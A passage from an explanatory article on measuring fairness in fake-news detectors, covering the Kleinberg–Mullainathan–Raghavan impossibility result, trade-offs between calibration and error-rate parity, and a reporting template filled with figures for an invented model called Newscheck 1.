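| False-positive rate | 10% | 2.6% |

The detector's flags would be equally reliable for entertainment and hard news, but it would be nearly four times as likely to flag a real entertainment story as a real hard news story. Raising the false-positive rate for hard news to the same 10% would remove that gap, but then only 47% of hard news flags would be correct.

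In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probability scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for fake items is the same in both groups, and the average score for real items is the same in both groups. The last two are versions of equal false-negative and false-positive rates.

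A short calculation shows why the three conditions conflict. Suppose fake items have an average score of *x* in both groups and real items have an average score of *y*. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so

*b* × *x* + (1 − *b*) × *y* = *b*.

Many values of *x* and *y* work for a single base rate, but the only solution for two different base rates is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the model makes no mistakes. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the model is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

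The most important condition depends on who is affected. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that in hiring, employers may care more about how well the selected candidates turn out, while applicants may care more about error rates. Similarly, a moderator may want flags to be equally reliable for every kind of news, while the publisher of a true story will care about the chance that it gets flagged.

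To test whether a model over-flags one kind of real news, researchers should compare false-positive rates. But a gap might reflect a real difference in base rates, so they should also report precision and false-negative rates. Whether that difference justifies the extra wrong flags is a moral question. Chouldechova likewise describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

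Equal error rates for two broad groups can hide differences within those groups. The 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* notes that researchers have to decide how finely to divide the groups. A model might label real entertainment and hard news stories as fake at the same overall rate, but mislabel a much larger share of stories about celebrities' health than about their films.

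### A reporting template

The template below gives results for an invented model, Newscheck 1. The main figures come from the first run of a prompt chosen in advance.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Newscheck 1, tested 2–6 November 2026, web search off |
| Task | Judge a full article as "real", "fake" or "unsure" and give a score; publisher's name removed |
| Real items | 3,600 (1,800 entertainment, 1,800 hard news) |
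| Fake items | 1,200 (600 entertainment, 600 hard news) |
| Dates | Half before and half after the knowledge cutoff in each group |
| Labels | Two people checked every item without seeing the model's verdict and removed items they couldn't judge |
| Verdicts on real items | 324 fake (9%), 432 unsure (12%), 2,844 real (79%) |
| Verdicts on fake items | 864 fake (72%), 120 unsure (10%), 216 real (18%) |
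| False-positive rate | 9% (95% range 8.1% to 10.0%) |
| False-negative rate | 18% (95% range 15.9% to 20.3%) |
| AUC | 0.91 |
| Expected results for 10,000 items, 5% fake | 855 wrong flags, 360 correct flags, 90 fakes called real |
| False-positive rate by date | 5% before the cutoff, 13% after |
| False-positive rate by kind | Entertainment 11%, hard news 7%; gap of 4 points (95% range 2.1 to 5.9) |
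| False-negative rate by kind | 18% for both |
| Share of flags that are right, by kind | Entertainment 69%, hard news 77%, with 25% of each group fake |
| Wordings and runs | Five wordings, both label orders, three runs of each; false-positive rate between 7% and 12% |
| Changed verdicts on real items | 4% with the same prompt, 9% with a different wording |
| Overall imbalance | More likely to call a fake item real than a real item fake |
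| Group gap | More likely to call real entertainment news fake than real hard news, with all five wordings |
| Not tested | Headlines alone, other languages, web search |
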